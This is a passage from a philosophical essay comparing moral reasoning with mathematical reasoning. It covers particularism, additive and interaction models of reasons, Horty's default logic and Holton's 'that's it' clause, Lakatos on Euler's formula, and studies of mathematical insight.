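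Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. For example, if being good simply is being a pleasure that isn't malicious, it is no accident that malice stops pleasure from counting. The dispute also matters for learning, because someone who has noticed an accidental regularity in past cases has no good reason to expect it in the next one.

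Selim Berker has a different objection to particularists. He argues that if they also hold that no finite function connects reasons to verdicts, they no longer have a coherent notion of a reason. They usually explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, but it's hard to see what counting in favour means if there is no way to state how it affects the verdict.

Tucker accepts both holism and addition. In his model, everything that can be a reason has a default weight, independent of context. Enablers and disablers determine whether it has weight in a particular case, and amplifiers (Dancy's intensifiers) and attenuators adjust that weight. The model then adds the adjusted weights. Suppose that benefiting Bert alone weighs 10, as does benefiting Ernie alone, but benefiting both weighs only 18. A holist can reconcile this apparent counterexample with addition by saying that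 each benefit weakens the other, so that each weighs 9 when both are present.

The drawback of this rescue is that the weights being added are no longer fixed separately. With ten features, the weight of each could depend on which of the other nine are present. That makes 512 contexts for each feature and up to 5,120 adjusted weights, enough to match any set of verdicts. The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that such a model has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker thinks we can work backwards from our verdicts to the weights, as scientists do when they infer something they can't observe. But this helps with new cases only if there are far fewer adjustments than the model allows.

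In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) considers the suspicion that additivity is trivial because we may always be able to choose values for the parts that add up to the values of the wholes. He answers that additivity is significant only where the parts can exist independently. For example, a tabletop can exist without a table, but nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.

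New cases can sometimes distinguish addition from interaction. Tucker imagines that he can save either his wife or two strangers, and it seems clear that he may save his wife. The marriage could be a separate reason with at least the weight of a life, or it could amplify his reason to promote her wellbeing. Both hypotheses fit this case. But if the marriage always added the weight of a life, he could let a stranger die to cure his wife's headache, which is absurd. An amplifier would only make her headache matter more than a stranger's headache. The additivist can say that the separate reason exists only when her life is in danger, but this builds an interaction into the definition of a feature.

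### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling argues that addition fails even in cases with no strange reversals. In his main version of the model, $x_i$ is −1 when a feature is absent, so its absence counts against the act as much as its presence would count in favour. Two of his cases cause the difficulty:

- A witness should say that she saw a defendant plotting against the state only if saying so would be both honest and just. It might be unjust if the state is illegitimate.
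- You promised Grandma that you would give money to the homeless if you could afford it, and you meet a homeless person in need. You should give if you promised, if it would be kind, or both.

When exactly one of the two features is present, the total is either $w_1-w_2$ or $w_2-w_1$. Each is the negative of the other, so unless both are zero, one feature is enough by itself and the other isn't. Neither case fits that pattern, so the totals must be zero in both, and the verdict depends on how the model treats a tie. If a tie permits the act, the model is right about Grandma and wrong about the witness; if a tie forbids it, the reverse is true.

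An additivist could add a constant to the sum to make acts easier or harder to justify. But the witness's case needs a negative constant and Grandma's a positive one, and Keeling argues that nothing available to the additivist explains the difference. The explanation can't be that one case requires both features and the other only one, because that is what the model was supposed to explain. Ranking the features by priority doesn't help either, since he thinks honesty and justice can both be necessary in one case and each be sufficient in another.

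An additivist could reply that these reasons are derivative and that the ultimate reasons do add up. Even if Keeling is right, his dilemma is not evidence that moral verdicts lack rules. "Both" and "at least one" are among the simplest rules in logic, and a learner could infer either from four cases.

### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Nearly all moral philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. So some function maps the non-moral facts to moral verdicts. But this function might be only a very long list of fully described situations, each with a verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists and their opponents generally agree that such a list isn't a principle, because it contains irrelevant details and explains nothing.

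Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that right acts must have something in common besides being right. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to situations they haven't met before. The examples couldn't teach them to do this if right acts had nothing else in common. McKeever and Ridge argue similarly about moral knowledge, saying that people with good judgment can handle new cases only because a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and disablers affect those reasons in regular ways.

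Mark Schroeder replies that we often gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that the argument assumes too much about wise people's reliability in judging new cases. Other particularists compare moral judgment to perception. John McDowell holds that a good person knows what to do by seeing the situation in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. But people can also see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules, so quick, wordless judgment is weak evidence against rules.

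Some philosophers go further and argue, following Wittgenstein, that rules can never fully capture what it is to understand a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that particularism would then be true wherever people apply concepts. That would include mathematics, so the argument couldn't show that ethics is less compositional.

The pattern argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the pattern is simple. People might learn a pattern that is too complicated for anyone to write down. They might also learn it well enough to judge familiar kinds of case but not unfamiliar ones.

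### Counting with ten features

To make the dispute measurable, suppose that only ten yes-or-no features ever matter morally. They can occur in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations. An additive rule has ten weights to learn, and letting each pair of features interact adds 45 more (10 × 9 / 2). The table gives the totals for ten features and for thirty.

| Type of rule | 10 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|
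| Separate weights only | 10 | 30 |
| Weights and pairwise interactions | 55 | 465 |
| Interactions among up to five features | 637 | 174,436 |
| A separate verdict for every case | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |

Suppose people could say exactly how good or bad each act is, and that an act with none of the ten features scores zero. A learner who knew the rule was additive could work out every case from the ten cases with one feature each. If pairs could interact, the learner would also need the 45 cases with two features, but could then work out all those with three or more. Interactions are therefore compatible with easy-to-hard generalization, provided few features interact at once. Real judgments are less precise, so a learner would need more examples at every level.

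The table gives the maximum number of values each type of rule might need, but a particular rule can be much simpler. For example, "an act is permissible if it has an odd number of the features" takes one line to state, even though adding or removing any one feature reverses the verdict, and each feature counts in favour in half of its contexts and against in the other half.

An atomist who thinks simple features always have the same weight puts ethics in the first row. Kagan and Keeling reject that placement, but their arguments don't establish how far down ethics belongs. In 1930, W. D. Ross held that considerations such as gratitude always count in the same direction, but he didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall.

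McKeever and Ridge's finite stock of enablers and disablers suggests one of the middle rows. The handout's remark about Dancy's examples suggests that no reason has more than four conditions, in which case interactions among five features would be enough. Atomists who build the conditions into the reason belong in the middle rows too, because a learner still has to discover that freedom matters to promises even if "freely promised" counts as one feature. Tucker's model is compatible with any row, since it doesn't fix the number of modifiers. Experiments can measure how large the interactions are in people's judgments, but not whether those judgments are correct.

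Radical particularism doesn't fit even in the last row, because a list of 1,024 verdicts is still a finite rule, even though it explains very little. To deny that any finite rule covers ethics, a particularist has to deny that the list of relevant features is finite. Richard Holton defends roughly this sort of view, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Dancy later makes the more cautious claim that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, which could be true whichever row ethics belongs in.

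### Complicated or non-compositional

Most of the effects that holists describe would make moral verdicts complicated but still compositional, because a finite rule can include unequal weights, thresholds, disablers and even reversals. Moral verdicts would be non-compositional if there were no limit to the features that could change what a reason counts for, or if the verdict on a combination had no systematic connection with what its parts count for. In the second case, someone who knew 1,023 of the 1,024 verdicts would still have no basis for predicting the last.

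Someone who has seen only simple cases can get a complex one wrong even if a finite rule determines the answer. Suppose ten features interact only when all ten are present. The interaction has no effect on cases with fewer of them, so someone could judge all of those correctly and still misjudge the case with all ten.

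## Is a lemma's relevance like a moral reason's force?

If a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Mathematicians use this lemma, which goes back to Euclid, to show that √2 is not a fraction and that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. It doesn't help with the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle about covering a board with dominoes. Promises also matter in some cases and not in others, so someone could doubt that ethics is special in depending on context. But the lemma is still true when it is irrelevant, whereas a promise made under threat may give you no reason to keep it.

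### Inferences that new information can cancel

Inference is monotonic if adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If $n$ is divisible by 6, then $n$ is even. Learning that $n$ is also greater than 1,000, or that it is someone's house number, doesn't change this. You would have to give up the argument only if $n$ turned out not to be divisible by 6. All deductive logic is monotonic, so a mathematician can copy a proved lemma into any proof. A useless lemma makes the proof longer, but the proof is still valid.

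In defeasible inference, by contrast, new information can undermine a conclusion without making any premise false. Suppose a friend left a knife with you and now asks for it back. You conclude that you should give it to him. Then you learn that he means to stab his brother with it, and you withdraw the conclusion, even though it is still true that he left the knife with you and is asking for it.

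A lot of everyday reasoning is defeasible. If a timetable lists no train at three in the morning, you conclude that there isn't one, though a notice about a special service would change your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a range of logics for such inferences, which both philosophers and computer scientists have studied. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed one of them, default logic, which John Horty turned into a theory of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007).

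### Reasons as default rules

A default is a rule of the form "if $X$, then normally $Y$", and some defaults rank above others. Given the facts, the logic looks for a set $S$ of defaults that someone could consistently act on. It uses three tests:

- The facts *trigger* a default if, together with the conclusions of the defaults in $S$, they imply its premise. The premise is then a reason for the default's conclusion.
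- A default is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions in $S$ imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- A default is *defeated* if the facts trigger a higher-ranking default with an opposing conclusion.

A set is acceptable if

$$S = \{\delta : \delta \text{ is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated, given } S\}.$$

Since $S$ appears on both sides, a reasoner has to find a set that meets conditions which depend on the set itself. Horty also excludes sets whose rules support one another only in a circle. In a review of Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) points out that the logic is fairly simple to state if you postpone the complications.

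Four rules are enough for the knife:

- **Request:** if he asks for the knife he left with you, give it to him.
- **Danger:** if he means to stab someone with it, don't give it to him. This ranks above Request.
- **Sale:** if he has since sold the knife to your neighbour, disregard Request.
- **Errand:** if your neighbour has sent him to collect it, disregard Sale.

| What you know, besides his request | What happens to Request | Verdict |
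|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | It applies | Give it to him |
| He means to stab his brother | Danger defeats it | Keep it |
| He has sold the knife | Sale undercuts it | No reason to give it to him |
| He has sold it, and the buyer sent him | Errand removes Sale, so it applies | Give it to him |

When Danger defeats Request, your friend's asking is still a reason. You might owe him an explanation, and the knife once he has calmed down. But when Sale undercuts Request, his asking is no reason, because a default that the reasoner must disregard cannot be triggered. Horty applies the theory to Dancy's argument for particularism. The table supports McKeever and Ridge's reply to that argument, because the rules are the same in all four rows even though your friend's asking is a reason in only three of them.

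The model's ranking compares rules two at a time, so two weak reasons can't jointly defeat a strong one unless someone adds a rule for the pair. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) discusses how reasons accumulate as a separate topic. The model can also allow more than one acceptable set for the same facts. If you have promised the same evening to two friends and neither promise ranks higher, you can consistently act on either. By contrast, consistent mathematical premises never prove both a statement and its opposite.

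### The case for a difference of kind

On this view, context in mathematics affects only the search for a proof, by determining which lemmas are worth trying. Nothing outside a finished proof affects whether it is valid. In ethics, context also affects whether a conclusion is justified. You could know all the facts in the first row of the table, reason from them perfectly, and still be wrong because of a sale you hadn't heard about.

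This makes local checking harder. To check a step by modus ponens, you look at the lines it cites. To check that Request applies, you also have to establish that nothing defeats or undercuts it, which depends on what is absent from the case. Adding a definition to a DRAT proof is a little like this, but the checker already has a finite list containing every clause that could conflict with it.

It is also harder to notice that you have overlooked a moral consideration than that you have overlooked a lemma. A mathematician who overlooks the lemma she needs gets stuck and knows that she has no proof, but someone who overlooks the sale of the knife still gets an answer, and nothing in his argument shows that it is wrong. So a learner with a poor sense of moral relevance gives confident wrong verdicts, instead of just wasting time as he would in mathematics.

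### Holton's "that's it" clause

One reply is that this compares a carefully stated theorem with a moral principle that leaves out its exceptions, such as "Killing is wrong." If a principle included all of them, no further fact could overturn it.

Richard Holton found a way to include the exceptions without listing them, in his half of a symposium, Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*. He starts from an argument that particularists use. For any principle that certain features make an act good, they say, we can think of a further feature that would make such an act bad. If we amend the principle, we can find an exception to the amended version, and so on. Since adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, it seems that no moral argument from a principle was ever valid. Holton's solution is to add a premise:

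1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no true principle and true facts supersede the ones in the argument. One argument supersedes another if it starts from a more specific description of the act and reaches an incompatible verdict. If the killing was in self-defence, a principle that permits killing in self-defence supersedes the one in the argument, and line 3 is false. The argument is still valid but has a false premise, like the argument about $n$ when $n$ isn't divisible by 6. On this reading, moral inference is monotonic.

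Holton points out that other practical arguments need something similar. If you want to talk to the most influential person at a party, you can't identify that person from a list of guests unless the list is complete. A utilitarian who adds up the pleasures and pains an act causes must also know that none are missing.

The clause makes the argument monotonic, but it moves the difficulty into line 3. You can't check that line by looking at the rest of the argument, because it concerns every other fact and principle. Holton accepts that we can never be certain of it and thinks some doubt is appropriate.

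Mathematicians use clauses like this too. Under a standard definition, 1 is a positive integer, the number after any positive integer is a positive integer, and nothing else is. The last part is a "that's it" clause, but it is true by definition, so no later discovery can add a positive integer that the definition missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar case from Ravi Thakral, who compares moral principles with generalisations such as "tigers have stripes". Some of these generalisations have no exceptions, and his example is that bishops in chess move diagonally. People made up the rules of chess, so they could decide that there would be no exceptions. Unless we can settle morality by stipulation too, we have to find out whether line 3 is true.

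Holton's answer to a technical objection points to another difference. The objection concerns the absurd principle "if something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". To refute it, we need a killing for which "that's it" is true in an argument that uses the principle. But a second principle, "if something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it", is more specific and gives the opposite verdict, so it always supersedes the first. "That's it" is then always false in arguments that use the absurd principle, so the principle has no counterexamples.

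Holton replies that a principle with an idle condition such as "grass is green" isn't a moral principle at all, though he admits the details still need working out. In mathematics, a theorem with an idle condition is inelegant but still a theorem. So even in Holton's monotonic version of ethics, relevance helps determine which principles are true, whereas a lemma's relevance never affects whether it is true.

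### Whether anyone could list the conditions

If we could list every exception, we could replace "that's it" with the list. Holism allows for such a list. In Holton's example, adding alkaline material to a compost heap can help or harm the worms, depending on how acidic the heap is, but a finite rule covers every case. Besides holism, particularists need the relevant considerations to be endless or, as Holton adds, at least too many to survey.

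Nobody has shown that the exceptions to a moral principle are endless, and they could well reduce to a finite list of conditions. Particularists rely on our always being able to think of another exception, and at first we can. Killing is wrong except in self-defence, but self-defence doesn't justify it if a push would have stopped the attacker, unless the defender had no way of knowing that. After a while, though, the new exceptions start to look like applications of the same few conditions: the force was necessary, it was proportionate, and the defender's beliefs were reasonable.

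But "proportionate" and "reasonable" are evaluative words. Cullity notices the same problem with enjoyment, while setting out a view he rejects. If sadistic enjoyment is no reason to act, saying that only non-sadistic enjoyment is a reason would still let in other malicious enjoyment, and the enjoyment of destruction that harms nobody. The only short way to exclude all of these seems to be a word such as "innocuous". So a finite list seems possible in moral language, but much less likely in neutral descriptions of what happened. Someone who had memorised the moral list would still have to judge whether the force was proportionate, and could get that wrong in a new case.

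Exceptions can also arise without a competing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in "privileged" conditions, and that a game where deception is part of the fun falls outside them. The rule against lying loses its point in such a game, so nothing has to outweigh it. Their account is probably closer to how people think about lying, but we still have to work out which conditions are privileged.

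Particularists face a problem if they allow any feature to be a reason in some context, because the fact that an act would keep a promise then seems to have no special status compared with, say, the colour of your shoelaces. Some particularists reply that promises, unlike shoelaces, matter by default. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or don't solve the problem, and that particularists should stop allowing just anything to be a reason. This conclusion makes a finite list of possible reasons more plausible but doesn't supply one.

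Holton also compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms, and no infinite set that a program could list, yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. We don't conclude from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn, so we shouldn't conclude that about ethics just because no finite set of principles covers it.

This is a good answer to the charge that particularism would make ethics unlearnable. The parallel is weaker when people change their minds. A new axiom of arithmetic lets us prove more and leaves every old proof valid, but an overlooked moral consideration can show that the "that's it" clause was false in arguments people had already accepted. Holton sees no important difference, because a principle that contains the clause never leads to a falsehood by itself. He is right about the principles, but people who relied on them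 may still have reached the wrong verdict.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

It is also possible to argue that mathematics is less permanent than it looks. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, argued that informal mathematics doesn't grow by steadily accumulating theorems that are beyond doubt. It grows when people criticise and improve their guesses. His example is a formula of Euler's for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

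$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Lakatos sets the discussion in an imaginary classroom, where the teacher gives this proof:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is one face fewer, so we need to show that $V-E+F$ is now 1. For the cube, it is 8 − 12 + 5.
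2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. Again the total stays the same.
4. One triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so $V-E+F$ is 4. The proof fails at its first step. If you cut out an outer face, you can stretch the outer surface flat, but the surface of the hollow is left over.

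One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to say that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron. In *Grappling with Monsters*, Campbell points out that this saves the theorem but makes it cover fewer objects. Another response, lemma-incorporation, looks for the assumption that failed and makes it a condition of the theorem. The formula then applies to polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed (other counterexamples call for a condition on the faces as well). In *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, Baskent (2012) describes how counterexamples become new examples and open up new fields of inquiry. The hollow cube became an example in topology, and Bağçe and Başkent (2009) outline the topology behind each of Lakatos's cases. A hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each of which contributes 2, so 4 is the right answer.

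This looks much like what happened to "killing is wrong". Someone proposed a generalisation, someone else found a counterexample, and the generalisation gained a condition. If mathematical statements change their standing in the same way as moral ones, the only difference between the fields might be that mathematicians revise their statements less often.

But the revision may have replaced one claim with another without changing whether either was true. If "polyhedron" covers any solid with flat faces, Euler's formula was false before anyone thought of the hollow cube, and the repaired theorem, with its conditions, was already true. *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice* (2011) calls this picture of fixed concepts "Fregean", after the logician Gottlob Frege, and contrasts it with a "Lakatosian" one on which concepts can be modified. On the Lakatosian picture, early users of the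 formula may have had too indefinite a concept of a polyhedron to settle whether a hollow cube was one, and there may be no answer to which theorem they meant. The contrast need not be sharp, since De Benedetto (2023) treats concepts as more or less Lakatosian.

Even if Lakatos is right about concepts, his example isn't a case of defeasible inference. Learning about the planned stabbing doesn't change the meaning of any word. The dispute over polyhedra is more like a puzzle from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, uses to show that applying a principle takes judgment. A park bans vehicles, and someone has to decide whether a Jeep that stands there as a war memorial counts as one. After that, the rule applies by ordinary deduction. Mathematicians likewise need judgment to choose good definitions, but they use it before the proof, which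 is still monotonic.

Mathematicians can also exclude the hollow cube from the theorem and lose only some generality. Moral agents don't have this freedom. If your friend is at the door asking for his knife, you can't exclude his case, because you have to do something.

Theorems sometimes lose their standing for the simpler reason that their proofs contained a mistake. Lakatos remarks that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take decades or even centuries. So mathematicians' confidence is defeasible, like everyone's, but a proof with a mistake was never valid.

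The replies therefore narrow the difference in kind but do not remove it. A mathematician can fix the list of relevant conditions by definition, while someone making a moral judgment has to find out whether the list is complete. How much this matters in practice depends on how often an unlisted consideration changes a verdict.

### Defeasible rules a machine can check

None of this explains why moral verdicts have no mechanical check. A program could easily apply the four rules about the knife, since there are only sixteen possible sets of them to test. Tax software already applies rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. Default logic is harder to automate when its rules use full first-order logic, because a program must then confirm that nothing contradicts a default before applying it. That requires establishing that a certain sentence has no proof, which no program can always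 do.

Monotonic rules can also be impossible to apply mechanically. A simple form of utilitarianism has a single principle, to do whatever produces the most happiness, and allows no exceptions. No further fact could defeat this principle, but nobody can calculate all the effects of an act on everyone's happiness. Väyrynen also notes that a principle can be a reliable guide even if applying it requires judgment.

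The bigger obstacle to a mechanical check is that people disagree about the rules and their ranking. If two people disagreed about whether Danger should outrank Request, each could run a program with their own ranking. Both programs would work correctly, and each person would get the verdict they expected.

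## What mathematicians report and what laboratory studies of insight find

The right definition can shorten a proof enormously, but logic doesn't explain how anyone thinks of it. Perhaps people find definitions through many small moves, each of which they could have practised on easier problems. Step-chaining would then hold in a modified form, because most of the easy steps would be part of the search and not the finished proof. Or perhaps hard problems need an insight step, a move that makes the problem tractable but that no routine procedure supplies. Practice on easy problems might then never teach people to make that move.

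### Poincaré on the omnibus

In his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré hoped studying how mathematicians think would reveal what is most essential in the human mind. He thought the order of the inferences in a proof matters more than the inferences themselves. He admitted that he couldn't add without making mistakes, so a low error rate on easy steps can't be what made him a great mathematician.

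His main example is his own work on Fuchsian functions in about 1880. The sine of a number stays the same when you add 2π to the number. Fuchsian functions stay the same under a richer set of transformations, which take $z$ to $(az+b)/(cz+d)$. Poincaré described how he discovered them:

1. For two weeks he tried to prove that no such functions existed. Then one night, after drinking black coffee, he couldn't sleep, and ideas seemed to collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that one class of these functions exists.
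2. He deliberately looked for a way to write them as a quotient of two series, using an analogy with functions he already knew, and succeeded without difficulty.
3. He left on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that his transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of this, carried on with his conversation, and checked it when he got home.

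Only the third stage fits the popular picture of an idea that comes from nowhere. In that stage, he identified objects in one subject with objects in another instead of extending a chain of reasoning, so he could use what geometers already knew.

Poincaré wrote this account nearly thirty years later, and people tend to remember such events as neater than they were. Documents from the time support part of his account. The essay he entered for a prize in May 1880 doesn't mention non-Euclidean geometry, but a supplement he sent in June does. He also admitted that he had sometimes felt equally certain of ideas that turned out to be wrong, and nobody would know about the idea on the omnibus if it had been one of those.

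His own explanation was that the unconscious mind combines ideas, and a sense of beauty lets only the promising combinations into consciousness. On this theory, a flash of insight is the end of a search that the searcher couldn't observe. So even his story is compatible with the view that discovery consists of small moves.

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard was dissatisfied with a questionnaire that a mathematics journal had published, partly because few leading mathematicians had answered it and it didn't ask about failures. For a book published in 1945, he asked mathematicians in America how they thought. Nearly all reported using vague images instead of words or algebra, though he gave no figures. Since he asked successful mathematicians, his survey can't show whether unsuccessful ones think differently.

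Hadamard described the mental images he had while following Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies together all the primes up to, for example, 11 and adds 1, so any prime factor of the result must be a new prime. He pictured the primes as a confused mass, their product as a distant point, the next number as a second point just beyond it, and the new prime as a place somewhere between the mass and the first point. He needed this picture to grasp the argument as a whole, whereas a program can check the proof line by line without doing so. But Hadamard regarded mathematical invention as one case of invention in general, along with invention in art and technology. If he was right, the need for insight doesn't set mathematics apart from other fields.

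### Making a problem easier

George Pólya tried to teach students how to find a better version of a problem. His *How to Solve It* (1945) recommends auxiliary problems, which you solve only because they may help with the original one. For example, to solve

$$x^4 - 13x^2 + 36 = 0,$$

let $y = x^2$. The auxiliary problem is $y^2 - 13y + 36 = 0$, which anyone who knows quadratic equations can solve. Its solutions are 4 and 9, so $x$ is ±2 or ±3.

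Students can learn this substitution from easy cases. Choosing an auxiliary problem for an unfamiliar theorem is harder, because there are many candidates and most don't help. Pólya warned that time spent on an auxiliary problem may be wasted. He suggested questions solvers can ask themselves, such as whether they know a related problem with the same unknown. These questions narrow the search, but the solver still has to think of the related problem.

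In his memoir *Récoltes et semailles*, Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, compared solving a mathematical problem to opening a nut. You can crack the nut with a hammer and chisel, or soak it for weeks or months until you can open the shell by hand. He preferred soaking, which in mathematics means developing general theory around a problem until the solution is almost obvious.

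Every step of a proof in this style may be easy, which seems to favour step-chaining, but much of the difficulty has moved into the definitions, which someone has to choose long before it is clear they will help. The approach also doesn't always work as planned. Grothendieck's theory led to proofs of most of the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. He expected more general theory to settle the last and hardest one, but in 1974 his former student Pierre Deligne published a proof that combined Grothendieck's theory with an ingenious argument from another subject.

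### How close solvers feel to a solution

Psychologists can observe people while they solve problems instead of relying on their memories. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) asked people to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line from "cold" to "hot". These warmth ratings should rise gradually if solvers approach an answer step by step, but stay low until the end if the answer comes suddenly.

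In a first experiment, with usable data from 19 participants, warmth ratings rose more gradually on multistep puzzles than on insight puzzles. In the second, 73 psychology students had up to four minutes for each problem. Half the problems were algebra exercises, such as factorising $x^2+6x+9$. The others were insight puzzles, such as how to plant four trees all the same distance from one another. (One tree has to stand on a mound or in a hollow.) Among the 39 students with usable ratings, warmth rose gradually before a correct answer in algebra but hardly at all in the insight puzzles.

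This was only a tendency, with an average correlation of 0.35 between problem type and the steepness of the rise. If you picked an algebra exercise and an insight puzzle that the same student had solved, the algebra exercise would show the steeper rise about two times in three.

Before they started, the students also predicted how well they would do. Data from 48 of them gave these results:

| | Algebra | Insight puzzles |
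|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 73% | 59% |
| Actual success | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking of the problems and that student's results | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the whole group's success rates and a student's results | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Students could barely predict which insight puzzles they would solve, but the group's success rates predicted this well. So even when a solution feels sudden, the puzzle's difficulty can be quite consistent from person to person.

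The students had learned procedures for the algebra but not for the puzzles, so the experiment mainly compared familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show that solvers approach mathematical answers gradually in general. Metcalfe and Wiebe had also chosen puzzles that other researchers called insight problems, and they admitted that this criterion was "not well defined". They proposed defining an insight problem as one where the warmth ratings jump. But under that definition, it is no longer a discovery that the ratings jump on insight problems.

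Ormerod and Ross accuse some researchers of a "phenomenological fallacy" and want the feeling of insight studied separately from the process that produces discoveries. An older experiment shows why the feeling may be a poor guide to the process. Norman Maier (1931) asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. If someone was still stuck after at least ten minutes, Maier walked past the cord and made it swing slightly. According to *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*, only a third of the participants realised afterwards that he had given them a hint. Something Poincaré saw or heard on his excursion could have given him a hint too.

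### Cues on the mutilated chessboard

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (*In Search of Insight*, 1990) timed people on the mutilated chessboard puzzle, which becomes easy once you notice that every domino covers one square of each colour. They used four boards: one blank, one with coloured squares, one with the words "black" and "pink" in alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle fastest, and people with the blank board were slowest and needed more hints. Solvers may ignore the two colours because chessboards usually have them, but the words "bread" and "butter" are hard to ignore.

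The puzzle can be very hard without such a cue. One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on it, filled 61 pages of a notebook and still didn't solve it.

Kaplan and Simon argued that people find the new representation by ordinary search. A useful rule of thumb is to look for whatever stays the same across failed attempts. In this puzzle, if you place 30 dominoes and two squares remain, those squares always have the same colour. This rule is general enough to learn from easy problems. But it helps only if you are already thinking about colour, and on a blank board you would have to invent the colours first. The cues made it easier to think about colour, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use a representation within reach than of how they create one.

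In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better than non-experts on the same puzzle but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. So a step may require insight from one person and be routine for another. Metcalfe and Wiebe had already suggested that insight might depend on skill in a field. If so, a learner could make insight steps routine by studying enough examples, although a new problem might still need a step that none of the examples contained.

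### Whether insight is ordinary search

In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell compare the psychologist to someone watching a magician pull a rabbit from a hat. The spectator can enjoy the mystery or ask how the magician does it. Their answer is that people solve problems by searching. At each point, a solver compares the current state with the goal and chooses a move that seems to reduce the difference.

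A sudden solution is compatible with this theory. *An Elaboration Account of Insight* (MacLellan, 2011) argues that insight problems are hard because solvers' rules of thumb lead them in the wrong direction. Once they reformulate the problem, they find the answer quickly using the same kind of search. Solvers who are searching in the wrong place have no reason to feel that they are getting closer, even if they are about to reformulate the problem.

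For *AHA!* (1988), Kaplan built a small neural network to show that insight needs no special mechanism. It worked on Karl Duncker's puzzle of attaching a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and put the candle in it. All of Duncker's participants solved the puzzle when the tacks lay outside the box, but only 42.9% did when the tacks were in it. Kaplan's network produced one idea at a time, and he suppressed each idea that failed. When he made the box prominent, the fourth idea was a partial solution. When he made the box and tacks prominent as a single object, it took ten ideas, and when he strengthened that input, the network got stuck after eleven.

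The network reproduces the order of difficulty seen in people, but Kaplan had listed every possible idea in advance, including the right ones. In this respect the network resembles the theorem prover that finished Boolos's proof quickly after people had given it the definitions.

Other experiments suggest that search doesn't fully explain insight. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that people solved fewer insight problems when they were interrupted to describe their strategies, which is surprising if they were consciously working through steps. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* found some support for both theories in data on eye movements and solutions, but the theory based on changing how the problem is represented predicted performance better.

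Search and representation may also depend on each other. In a puzzle by George Katona, you must move three matches to turn five squares into four. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes a test with 168 people in which neither a hint about where to search nor a hint about how to see the puzzle differently had much effect alone, but people who received both did significantly better. The two hints interact, as features do in the moral examples.

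### Proofs in which nothing appears from nowhere

Pólya examined a mathematical rabbit in *With, or Without, Motivation?* (1949). For positive numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ with a finite sum, Torsten Carleman had proved that

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(a_1a_2\cdots a_n)^{1/n} < e\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}a_n.$$

Pólya's short proof begins by choosing numbers $c_n$ so that $c_1c_2\cdots c_n=(n+1)^n$. Readers can check everything that follows, but they have no idea where these numbers came from. He then explained how someone could find them:

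1. A geometric mean is never greater than the arithmetic mean. So the obvious first attempt is to replace each term on the left by $(a_1+\dots+a_n)/n$. This fails, because $a_1$ then gets the factor $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$, which is infinite.
2. The two means are close only when the numbers are nearly equal, but here the numbers have to shrink towards zero.
3. So first multiply each $a_n$ by a factor $c_n$ that grows roughly in proportion to $n$, to even them out, and compensate for these factors outside the mean.
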